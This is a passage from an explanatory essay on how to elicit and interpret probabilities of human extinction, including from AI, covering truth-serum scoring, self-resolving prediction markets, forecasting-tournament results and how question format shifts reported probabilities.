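This works only if the survey is large, people start from the same view of how opinion might be divided, and those who share an opinion draw the same conclusion from it about everyone else. The last condition could easily fail for AI risk. A researcher with worried colleagues and a worried member of the public with sceptical friends might both answer yes, yet make very different predictions. The incentive also disappears if everyone already knows how opinion is divided. If a recent survey has shown that 30% think yes, everyone will predict 30%, and both answers will score zero.

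Experiments suggest that the method can reduce false answers. Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, tested it mainly by asking people which items they recognized from lists that included some invented ones. People paid under the formula claimed to recognize fewer of the invented items than people in control groups did. Frank, Cebrian and colleagues (2017) ran larger tests in *Validating Bayesian truth serum in large-scale online human experiments*, and Karger and colleagues cite these as showing that the method makes people answer online surveys more honestly. Few respondents could verify the formula, so some of the effect may come from trust in an organizer who tells them that honest answers earn more.

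A person who claims to know an invented brand is lying or misremembering. Similarly, a forecaster might believe the probability of extinction is 3% but say 15% to sound suitably worried. The truth serum might well discourage her, but it wouldn't correct a forecaster who sincerely believes 15% because of a bad argument. If everyone in the survey had accepted the same bad argument, they could all answer honestly and be wrong. The method also requires a short list of answers, so an organizer would have to divide probabilities into ranges such as "below 1%" and "1% to 10%", which loses some of the precision that made betting odds attractive.

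### Self-resolving prediction markets

Neither method gives forecasters a running estimate that each of them can see and improve, as a market does. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, designed a market that provides one and settles without observing the outcome:

1. Traders arrive one at a time. Each sees all the earlier forecasts and replaces the latest one with her own.
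2. After each forecast, the market closes with some small fixed probability, so nobody knows who will be last.
3. The last trader's forecast takes the place of the outcome. Earlier traders gain if they moved the forecast toward it and lose if they moved it away.
4. The last few traders receive a flat fee instead.

If a trader changes the forecast from q₀ to q and the last forecast is r, her score is

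r × ln(q/q₀) + (1 − r) × ln((1 − q)/(1 − q₀)).

Suppose each point is worth $100 and a trader raises the probability of extinction from 10% to 15%. She earns $3.54 if the last trader says 20% and $1.22 if he says 15%, but loses $1.09 if he says 10%. The organizer could also let people trade Yes shares that pay one cent for each percentage point of the final probability. A share bought for 10 cents would then pay 20 cents if the last trader said 20%, even if extinction never happened.

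A trader may be able to profit by misleading later traders, because the formula pays more when she and the last trader agree on a forecast close to 0% or 100%. Suppose the forecast stands at 50% and she believes 60%. She earns about $2 if she reports 60% and the last trader agrees, but about $37 if she reports 90% and he believes her and reports 90% too.

Srinivasan and colleagues prevent this by ensuring that enough traders come between her and the last one. If each of them brings independent evidence, her bluff has almost no effect on the final forecast, so she does best to report what she believes. The last few traders get a flat fee because too few people follow them to correct a bluff. An organizer who wanted about 20 scored traders and five paid the flat fee would give the market a 4% chance of closing after each forecast.

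The proof assumes that traders are fully rational, are indifferent to risk, share the same prior and would interpret any evidence in the same way. It also assumes that each trader has information that is independent of the others' information, given the truth. People who forecast extinction meet few of these conditions. The worried people and the sceptics whom Karger described came to understand each other's arguments well but hardly changed their minds, which is not how people with a common prior should behave. Much of what forecasters know about the risk from AI also comes from the same few arguments, so twenty forecasters may have much less than twenty pieces of independent evidence.

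The design discourages traders from lazily repeating the previous forecast, because they earn nothing unless they move it. But it doesn't protect against an error that traders sincerely share. If they all rely on the same flawed model, the last trader will too, and the market will reward those who followed the model most closely. A trader who noticed the flaw would lose money by trading on it unless she could persuade the people after her.

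*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a review of such methods, is sceptical of these markets. It compares them to a bubble, because the shares have no value apart from what later traders think of them, and finds no other reason to expect them to work. It also rejects one apparent success, a market on whether published experiments would replicate. The replications took far longer than planned, so the researchers paid traders according to the final prices. The market predicted 75% of the eventual results correctly, but the traders had expected to be paid according to the replications, so their accuracy is no evidence about how people trade when they know that no outcome is coming.

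The comparison with a bubble is a little too harsh if the assumptions hold, because each trader then has good reason to expect the last forecast to reflect the truth. Experiments are needed to show whether real traders would behave that way, and Srinivasan and colleagues named them as the most important next step.

### Whether accurate forecasters agree about extinction

Reciprocal scoring and self-resolving markets both work better if the answers used for scoring come from good forecasters. We can identify good forecasters by their accuracy on questions that have already been settled, then look at their estimates of the chance of extinction. If the most accurate people gave consistently higher or lower estimates than everyone else, that would be a reason to trust their estimates more.

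The Forecasting Research Institute checked this in 2025, when 38 of the 172 questions in its 2022 tournament had been settled. The participants were 169 superforecasters and experts on particular risks. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that the correlations between participants' accuracy on those 38 questions and their estimates of various long-term risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Experts forecasting in their own fields were not noticeably more or less accurate than superforecasters.

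The first results don't favor either side, but the test may have been too weak to detect a real difference. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, from the newsletter Telling the Future, estimates that it takes around 100 different questions to distinguish consistently accurate forecasters from lucky ones. The tournament had settled well under half that number.

The questions were also an odd test of foresight, because many were about things that change slowly or about unlikely events that didn't happen. Individual participants failed to beat a simple rule that predicted no change. Someone who habitually expects little to change would have scored well on such questions and would probably also give extinction a low probability. So even if the accurate forecasters had been less worried, we couldn't have been sure that their judgement about extinction was better.

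The results on AI looked more favorable to the experts. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and domain experts 8.6%. Across four AI benchmarks, the superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the outcomes that occurred, compared with 24.6% for the experts. These results don't necessarily mean that the experts' greater worry about AI is also better founded.

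However, the experts' forecasts of climate technology were less accurate than the superforecasters'. The experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air by more than the superforecasters did. Although the AI and climate experts were different people, both groups expected faster change than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. These results are weak evidence about whether AI will kill everyone once it becomes powerful.

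Newer work tries to find good forecasters without waiting years for results. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* discusses a short test for this purpose and describes comparing answers with other forecasters' as almost as effective as comparing them with real outcomes. *The Wisdom of Many in Few* argues that people can spot talented forecasters before any of the events happen, by how similar their answers are to their peers'. This can work because, on ordinary questions, errors tend to scatter while well-informed answers cluster. On extinction, the forecasters form more than one cluster, and similarity to peers would favor the largest one.

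The next large group of the tournament's questions will be settled in 2030. They cover the arrival of advanced AI, employment and US spending on computer research, among other things. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and domain experts 9%. The results will show whether people who forecast well five to eight years ahead hold distinctive views about extinction.

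## How the form of the question changes the probability reported

Scoring rules and bets can give a forecaster a reason to report the number she has in mind, but they are much less useful if she doesn't have one. The Forecasting Research Institute asked the same group of people twice for the chance that humanity will go extinct by 2100. The median answer was 5% the first time and about 1 in 15 million the second.

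### Two answers from the same people

The survey accompanied the institute's 2022 tournament on existential risk, whose organizers wanted to compare ordinary people's estimates with those of superforecasters and experts. They recruited 912 college graduates through Prolific, a website where people answer surveys for pay, and asked them for percentages. The graduates' answers fell between those of the superforecasters and the experts. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that he first thought "we could have just asked random people on the internet".

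The organizers then went back to these people and showed them about ten events with known probabilities. For example, a tossed coin has a 1 in 2 chance of landing tails, a person has a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying from lightning in their lifetime, and a random newborn has a 1 in 10 million chance of becoming US president. This time the organizers asked people to give the chance of extinction as "1-in-X" by filling in X.

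| Median answer | Extinction by 2100 | Extinction from AI by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 1% | 0.38% |
| Experts (AI specialists in the last column) | 6% | 3% |
| Public, asked for a percentage | 5% | 2% |
| Public, shown examples and asked for "1 in X" | 1 in 15 million | 1 in 30 million |

The public's first answer for the chance of extinction, 5%, is 750,000 times its second, 1 in 15 million. In a world of 8 billion people, the first means 400 million expected deaths and the second about 530. A government weighing the cost of prevention would want to know which figure people believed.

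A prepaid bet wouldn't settle whether someone believes the probability is 5% or 1 in 15 million. The break-even repayment on $100 is only about $5 higher at 5%, and ordinary interest could easily hide that difference.

The estimated risk from AI relative to other dangers changed much less than the estimated level of risk. AI's median was 40% of the median for all causes in the first survey and 50% in the second, though this comparison is rough because medians don't have to add up to a total. People may have had a fairly steady opinion about how AI ranks among the threats to humanity but no steady opinion about how large those threats are.

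### Examples and scale changed together

The second survey differed from the first in both the scale and the examples, so we can't tell how much each contributed. Separating them would take four versions of the question, and the institute's two surveys covered only two:

| | No examples | Examples of rare events |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage | 5% | not asked |
| "1 in X" | not asked | 1 in 15 million |

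The scale may affect the probability people report. In the discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, a commenter pointed out that people usually see percentages in forecasts of things like elections, where the numbers run from about 5 to 95, and see "1 in a million" when they read about lotteries. Someone who wants to say that extinction is possible but extremely unlikely might therefore write 1% on one scale and 1 in a million on the other, and mean the same thing by both.

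Research on how people read risks gives this some support. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) reports that people generally find a 5% chance less alarming than the equivalent "1 in 20". If "1 in X" sounds more alarming, people have to choose a smaller probability to convey the same mild concern. This effect alone is unlikely to explain a 750,000-fold difference.

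The examples also affected the answers. When the institute later repeated the survey without the rarest examples, several people chose the lowest number still on the list. Karger suggested that these respondents may be very bad at judging small probabilities, or may be trying to say that the risk is tiny. In the second case, their answer puts extinction at the bottom of whatever list the researchers provided and is not really a credence.

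The order of the questions could also have affected the answers. Because the same people answered both versions, some may have taken the list of rare events as a hint that their first answers were too high. Giving each version to a different random group would remove this problem. Commenters on the announcement proposed two of the missing comparisons: percentages with the same rare events (0.0003% for lightning), and "1 in X" with more common events, such as a die landing on five or a 1 in 100 lifetime chance of dying in a car accident.

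The second answer may be the considered one, because people gave it after seeing what small probabilities look like. Karger thinks people often don't know the difference between 2% and 1 in 300,000, and he gives the example of Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission. As he recalls, she told a New York Times podcast that she had to be an optimist about AI and would lean toward a low estimate of the risk. When the interviewer asked if she meant zero, she said maybe 15%, the same number the Future Fund had used for a danger it took very seriously.

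The public's second answer, 1 in 15 million for all causes together, is also hard to defend. The tournament's superforecasters gave a median of 0.0043%, about 1 in 23,000, for extinction by 2100 from natural causes such as asteroids and volcanoes alone, which is more than 600 times as high.

A very small estimate also requires great confidence in the reasoning behind it. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that an expert who calculates the probability of a disaster is really giving its probability if her argument is sound. If A means that the argument is sound and X is the disaster, the full probability is

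P(X) = P(A) × P(X if A) + (1 − P(A)) × P(X if not A).

Suppose a forecaster has an argument for putting the probability of extinction at 1 in 15 million. She is 99.9% sure the argument is sound, and would say 1% if it were wrong. Her overall probability is then about 1 in 100,000, which is 150 times higher, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the argument is wrong. It is unlikely that most people in the survey had an argument good enough to justify 1 in 15 million.

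### Whether superforecasters and experts would change their answers as much

When Karger spoke to Rodriguez in 2024, the institute had not yet tried the second form of the question on superforecasters or experts. The superforecasters' median of 1% and the experts' median of 6% might have been much lower if it had used that form.

In the discussion of the tournament, an employee of the institute, writing in a personal capacity, expected the experts and superforecasters to be less affected than the public, because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are more used to working with probabilities. The critic who had raised the problem agreed but said this didn't show how much less. If switching to odds divided the superforecasters' median for AI by 1,000 and the experts' by 10,000, both groups would be much less affected than the public. But the superforecasters'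 median would still fall to about 1 in 260,000 and the experts' to about 1 in 330,000, and the experts would become the less worried group.

In the tournament, the superforecasters' median probability of extinction from AI by 2030 was 0.0001%, or 1 in a million. This suggests they were willing to give very small percentages, so the 0.38% for 2100 probably wasn't just the smallest number that came to mind.

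The experts' answers may have been steady because they were repeating a familiar number, which would be less reassuring. The organizers gave participants seven earlier estimates of AI risk to read, and four of them were 5%. Karger also saw experts base their forecasts on the philosopher Toby Ord's book about existential risk, while superforecasters objected that this was one philosopher's opinion. An expert who has seen 5% many times might well give that answer in any format, but the people she was repeating had mostly answered in percentages too.

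Another result is harder to interpret. The tournament asked people to predict one another's forecasts, as reciprocal scoring does. Matt Clancy's *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) compares the fifth of each group who did this best with the fifth who did it worst:

| | Best at predicting others | Worst at predicting others |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' estimate of extinction by 2100 | 0.4% | 7% |
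| Experts' estimate of extinction by 2100 | 1.1% | 32% |

Clancy suggests that the people in the first column plausibly understood their opponents' arguments best. They may also have been more careful with numbers, and if so, the percentage scale could have produced some of the high estimates. But even the most careful superforecasters gave an estimate of 0.4%, about 60,000 times the public's second answer. If the format inflated their estimates, the tournament doesn't show by how much.

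The experts' higher median may also reflect who took part. Concern about extinction is common in the effective altruism movement, and about 42% of the experts had attended one of its meetups, compared with 9% of superforecasters. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. Asking the remaining experts a better question would not correct for this.

The scale affects how large a disagreement looks, as well as how people answer. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that superforecasters and experts did not materially change each other's views in four months of discussion. On extinction from AI by 2100, the superforecasters' median fell from 0.5% to 0.38% and the AI experts' from 6% to 3%. The gap shrank by about half in percentage points, from 5.5 to 2.6, but only by about a third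 as a ratio, from 12 to about 8.

### What people think the question means

People can also give different numbers because they have different events in mind. The tournament counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people were left. Vasco Grilo, who later bet €10,000 against extinction, guessed that many forecasters were imagining the loss of between 99% and 99.99% of the population. A loss of 99.99% would leave 800,000 people alive, which is 160 times the tournament's threshold. He suggested asking about a range of population losses, so that forecasters would notice how many more people would have to die before humanity counted as extinct.

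He also suggested breaking extinction into steps, and guessed that the estimates would then be much lower. They might be, but partly because of arithmetic. If a forecaster divides a catastrophe into five steps and gives each a 50% chance once the earlier ones have happened, her overall estimate is about 3%. If she uses ten steps and still gives each 50%, it is about 0.1%. She should give smaller steps higher probabilities, but it is easy not to raise them enough.

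Even specialists can report different probabilities when the wording of a question changes. In 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers and gave different versions of some questions to different people. One version asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity, and the median answer was 5%. Another asked for the probability that human inability to control advanced AI would cause the same outcome, and the median answer was 10%. Nobody could coherently give the second question the higher probability, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI could cause that outcome. Mentioning loss of control may have brought a vivid story to mind, much as a list of rare events brings small numbers to mind.

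A third version added a limit of 100 years, and the median stayed at 5%. Researchers may think that any catastrophe would come within a century, or 5% may be the number that many people write when they think something is unlikely but worth worrying about.

The same survey found a much larger effect on dates. Researchers gave even odds that by 2047 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. When the question was about fully automating every occupation, the date for even odds was 2116. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the two dates should be similar, but they were 69 years apart.

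The reported probability also depends on how the answers are summarized. The question with a median of 5% had a mean of 16.2%, because a minority of researchers gave very high probabilities. Both figures are correct, but AI researchers will seem more worried to a reader who sees only the mean than to one who sees only the median.

Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, adapted that question for an audience at Harvard on March 11, 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. About 180 people came, and 89 answered the survey both before and after the event. Their median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range.

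In the Harvard version, respondents had to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention", so they estimated the probability of extinction only for that case. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that governments leave the companies alone. She puts extinction at 25% if they do and 5% if they intervene, so her overall credence is 15% (0.50 × 25% + 0.50 × 5%). She would answer 15% to the researchers' question and 25% to the Harvard one without contradicting herself.

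The assumption that the companies proceed unimpeded probably can't explain most of the gap between the researchers' 5% and the audience's initial 50%. If it explained the whole gap, someone who gave 50% under the assumption would have an overall credence of 5%, and so could give the assumption at most a 10% chance of being true. Few people who came to hear Soares in 2026 are likely to have been that sure somebody would intervene. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that the assumption may have raised estimates, but they also list self-selection, the different populations, more than two years of AI progress, and the change from free answers to ranges as possible causes. Nobody at the event answered a version without the assumption, so the survey doesn't measure its effect.

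The choice of ranges also affects the result. Respondents chose from seven, from "Under 5%" to "Above 95%", and may have taken the middle one, 40–60%, as a typical answer. The lowest range was described as "very unlikely or impossible". Kestin and Soares replaced each range with its midpoint to calculate averages, so somebody who believed the probability was 1 in 15 million would have counted as 2.5%.

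Wide ranges can also exaggerate a change. If we treat each answer as the midpoint of its range, the median rose from 50% to 70%, but the mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people (61%) chose the same range both times, but enough people near the middle of the group moved to a higher range to raise the median.

The before-and-after comparison keeps the wording fixed, so it gives some indication of how settled people's opinions were. Among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, 60% gave a higher answer after about an hour of talk and discussion, and nobody gave a lower one. Among the 32 who had heard a great deal, 75% didn't change their answer. Of the ten who called themselves experts, eight kept their answer and two lowered it. This fits the view that people who have thought about AI risk are less likely to change their minds, though the comparison tests the effect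 of arguments, not question formats. Some of the newcomers may also have felt that they were supposed to look persuaded.

### Whether odds and money make answers more truthful

Betting odds are supposed to make people turn a vague feeling into a more careful estimate by having them imagine a loss. The psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein tested this in *Knowing with Certainty* (1977). They asked people to choose between two possible answers to general-knowledge questions and say how sure they were. People were overconfident whether they answered with probabilities or with odds. Those who gave extreme odds that they were right, such as 1,000 to 1, were wrong far more often than those odds implied.

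When the researchers offered a game with real money based on the odds people had stated, many accepted, although it was a bad deal for anyone as overconfident as they were. Suppose someone gives odds of 1,000 to 1 that each of 100 answers is correct. If those odds are right, she has only about a 10% chance of making even one mistake. If she instead gets ten answers wrong, paying $1,000 for each and receiving $1 for each correct answer, she loses $9,910 overall.

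So willingness to bet can show that someone is sincere without showing that their stated probability is reliable. The same caution applies to the public's second answer about extinction. A person who puts the chance at 1 in 15 million is claiming to be almost 15 million to 1 sure that humanity will survive the century, and people are often wrong at much shorter odds. However, general-knowledge questions ask which of two answers is right, and people may behave differently when they judge a rare event directly.

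Paying for accuracy doesn't reliably help either. Schlag, Tremewan and van der Weele, in *A penny for your thoughts* (2025), describe paid elicitation methods as risky choices that encourage people to report truthfully. This depends on people responding to the payments as the theory predicts. In *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (2022), Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson examined one of the most respected methods, the binarized scoring rule, in which a more accurate report earns a better chance of winning a fixed prize. In theory, even someone who dislikes risk does best by reporting honestly.

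In the experiment, Danz and colleagues told people the chance of an event and then asked them to report it, so a false report was easy to spot. People who received full information about the payments made more false reports than people who received less. The false reports tended to be too close to 50%. When the researchers removed the question about beliefs and let people choose among the payments, most didn't choose the one that is best according to the theory.

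A pull toward 50% would be especially harmful for estimates of extinction risk, because even a small distortion can be much larger than the true credence. If the pull turns a credence of 20% into a report of 25%, a funder may not mind. If it adds even one percentage point to a credence of 0.01%, the report is about 100 times too high. Danz and colleagues did not study probabilities this small, so we can't assume the effect would be the same size.

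The tournament's main estimates avoid this problem because forecasters earned nothing for them. Karger said that the institute set aside money to reward accurate short-term forecasts in 2024 and 2030, but that a $10 prize for being right about 2100 would motivate hardly anyone. On extinction, participants earned money for predicting each other's answers but not for their own, so the published medians, like the Future Fund's odds, depend on unpaid effort.

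### Asking about probabilities below 1%

After getting two conflicting answers, the institute planned to study whether good forecasters can tell very small probabilities apart, as Morris (2023) describes in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*. People usually treat an unlikely event as impossible, but they tend to give it too much weight once they are asked to think about it. On this account, merely asking about extinction may raise the probability people report.

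The plan was to check whether forecasters contradict themselves about tiny probabilities, and to test their accuracy in simulated worlds where the researchers know the true chances. Morris says this matters because some advocates of precaution argue that if forecasters can't distinguish 0.001% from 0.000001%, we should treat the second as the first. A commenter replied that few people ever think about chances as small as 0.000001%, so they are probably more likely to say 0.001% when they mean 0.000001% than the reverse. If so, using the higher figure would be too cautious.

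Karger demonstrated one method on his interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez. He asked her for the chance that a person in the United States will die from a bee or wasp sting, and she guessed less than 1 in a million. He then told her that the chance for lightning was about 1 in 300,000. She thought stings probably killed more people than lightning, and changed her answer to 1 in 70,000. The right answer was about 1 in 50,000, so her first guess was at least 20 times too low and her second was close.

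This is only one person and one question, but it shows that an example of a rare event can raise the answer rather than lower it. Rodriguez's answer rose because Rodriguez knew something about how stings compare with lightning. People know much less about how lightning compares with extinction from AI. Karger suggested asking intermediate questions first, such as the chance that lightning will kill a random person 50 years from now, where past data still help but technology may have changed.

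By then a larger experiment, led by Karger's colleague Pavel Atanasov, had collected answers from a few hundred people. Karger said some ways of asking were producing more accurate forecasts of unlikely events than others, but he didn't know whether the result would hold up, or even whether quick answers were worse than careful ones.

Better evidence suggests that small differences are worth recording. Jeffrey Friedman, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, studied how much information is lost when forecasts become less precise. He told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that forecasters gained most from precision when they described very small probabilities. His example was the difference between 5% and 2%. The finding supports asking for a more precise answer than "unlikely", but it doesn't show that anyone can tell 1 in 100,000 from 1 in a million.

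For probabilities below 1%, "1 in X" or a count out of a large fixed number is probably better than a percentage. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* suggests that frequencies may be more useful in this range because percentages need decimals, and it is easy to misplace a zero in 0.0001%. But it also advises against comparing "1 in X" figures with different values of X, which is what the institute's list of examples asked people to do. Rewriting the figures with a common denominator makes them easier to compare:

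| | Percentage | Out of 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Public's first answer for extinction by 2100 | 5% | 500,000 |
| Superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 | 1% | 100,000 |
| Superforecasters' median for extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% | 38,000 |
| Dying from lightning in a lifetime | 0.0003% | 33 |
| A newborn becoming US president | 0.00001% | 1 |
| Public's second answer for extinction by 2100 | 0.000007% | 0.7 |

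This format isn't neutral either, because people tend to find a risk more alarming when the first number is larger. "33 in 10 million" may therefore sound worse than "1 in 300,000". The advice also comes from research on how people understand probabilities that somebody else gives them. Karger's early results are the only direct evidence here on whether a format also helps people produce accurate probabilities themselves.

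An interviewer can protect against some of these effects by asking in more than one format. One of Morris's commenters suggested first asking for the order of magnitude (between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100, between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, or lower still) and then having the forecaster narrow it down. She doesn't need to know anything about lightning, but the interviewer has to let her go as low as she likes, or she may settle on the last step offered, as people settled on the last example. The interviewer can then convert her answer to a percentage and a number out of 10 million, and ask if she still agrees with it.

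The same commenter proposed showing people what their answers imply. If someone gives a 1% probability to extinction from all biological causes and 0.8% to extinction from natural pandemics, her answers imply that natural pandemics account for 80% of the biological risk. If she didn't mean that, she can change one of the numbers.

It would also help to start half of the forecasters at 1 in 10 and work down, and the other half at 1 in a billion and work up. If both halves finish near 1 in 100, that number probably reflects what they believe. If one half finishes at 1 in 50 and the other at 1 in 500,000, the starting point influenced their answers, and publishing either group's median as a fair betting price would be misleading.
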